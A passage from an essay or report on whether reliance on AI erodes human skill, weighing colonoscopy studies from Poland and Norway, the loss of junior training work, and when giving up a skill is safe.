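| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

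Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and in the second period they did about four-fifths as many examinations without AI as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have looked less carefully without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

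The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and these people may have had fewer adenomas. That would have lowered detection with the AI on as well. Detection with the AI on was lower than detection before the clinics had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The study also did not include clinics without AI, so it cannot show whether detection fell there too.

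The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. By my calculation, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Unusually high rates often fall without any particular cause, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raise for the clinics that started with the highest rates.

One objection, reported by Margondai and colleagues, seems weaker to me. Critics argue that real skill loss should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per examination, which did not fall significantly. That number did drop by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, roughly the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas didn't change, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth.

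*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. The nine main studies it appraises don't include a Norwegian trial published in June, which found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

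| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall of up to about five points. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

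The two studies asked different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI has gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

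We can't infer much from any of this about seven years of dependence like the accountants'. Finding a growth on a screen also requires different skills from working out why a balance sheet is wrong. Aviation research cited by Margondai and colleagues suggests that the second kind of skill is lost more easily. Pilots who relied on automation could still handle the controls well, but they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

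### Newcomers who never do the routine cases

A partner at KPMG in India, writing in Business Today, says credit analysts and claims specialists developed judgement by doing the work, making mistakes and having someone correct them. Companies often automate this junior work first, which removes the training that produced the experienced people they now want as reviewers. The article gives no data, but Amy and Mary fit the description.

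A company could take a long time to notice that it is losing the skill of judging. Suppose a lender has 20 senior credit analysts, loses one a year, and needs five years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors today, the people already in training will fill the gaps for five years. After 15 years it will have ten senior analysts. If it then starts hiring juniors again, it will have about five senior analysts by the time the first new hires are trained.

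Working beside an AI might teach newcomers what routine cases used to teach. Pedersen and colleagues expected the less experienced doctors to keep the improvement they showed with AI, but found no significant learning. The rate after AI was 36.3%, up from 31.9%, but much of the difference arose because three of the seven doctors, who had found fewer polyps than average from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the first day.

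There is more evidence on young people's jobs than on their skills. The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) estimates that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Remote work could explain the gap instead, because many of these jobs can be done from home and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them.

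Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figure measures jobs, not skill. Someone who can't find a job as a junior credit analyst may still learn to assess borrowers elsewhere, and an analyst who gets the job may learn very little if she spends her days approving a model's recommendations. To measure the loss of skill, a lender would need to have new and experienced analysts assess the same files without the software, and repeat the test with later recruits.

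### Skills that nobody will need

Defenders of automation can reply that people have always given up skills when better tools came along, and have usually been right to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand in a car. Some tools don't weaken the skill at all. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. They add that a student using a calculator still does the thinking, whereas generative AI can also compose the argument, so the comparison may not hold.

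The reply holds when no one will need to take over the task or check the result. A company's staff can safely forget how to add up invoices by hand, because if one program fails, they can use another. The accounting firm met neither condition. People had to take over when it withdrew its program, and its accountants were responsible for reports they could no longer check.

Sometimes a person can check a result without being able to produce it. Sumner, for instance, used automatic tests to check his agents' translation of Bun. A company can also pay an outside expert to take over, as the accounting firm did, but it then depends on the supplier to keep such experts and charge a reasonable price. If all the supplier's clients lose the same skill, they may all need its few experts at once.

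The case for keeping people because systems miss context is weaker if those people lose the ability to judge how much the context matters. The food wholesaler's account manager will still notice roadworks as long as she visits restaurants. But if the software makes nearly all the credit decisions, she may lose her sense of how much late payment a closed street can explain, which she needs to decide whether to overrule the software.

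All this evidence concerns how people assess particular cases. None of the studies measured whether people also get worse at deciding how much different outcomes matter. For example, a bank's fraud committee may set its threshold for blocking cards badly if none of its members has ever spoken to a customer whose card was blocked abroad.
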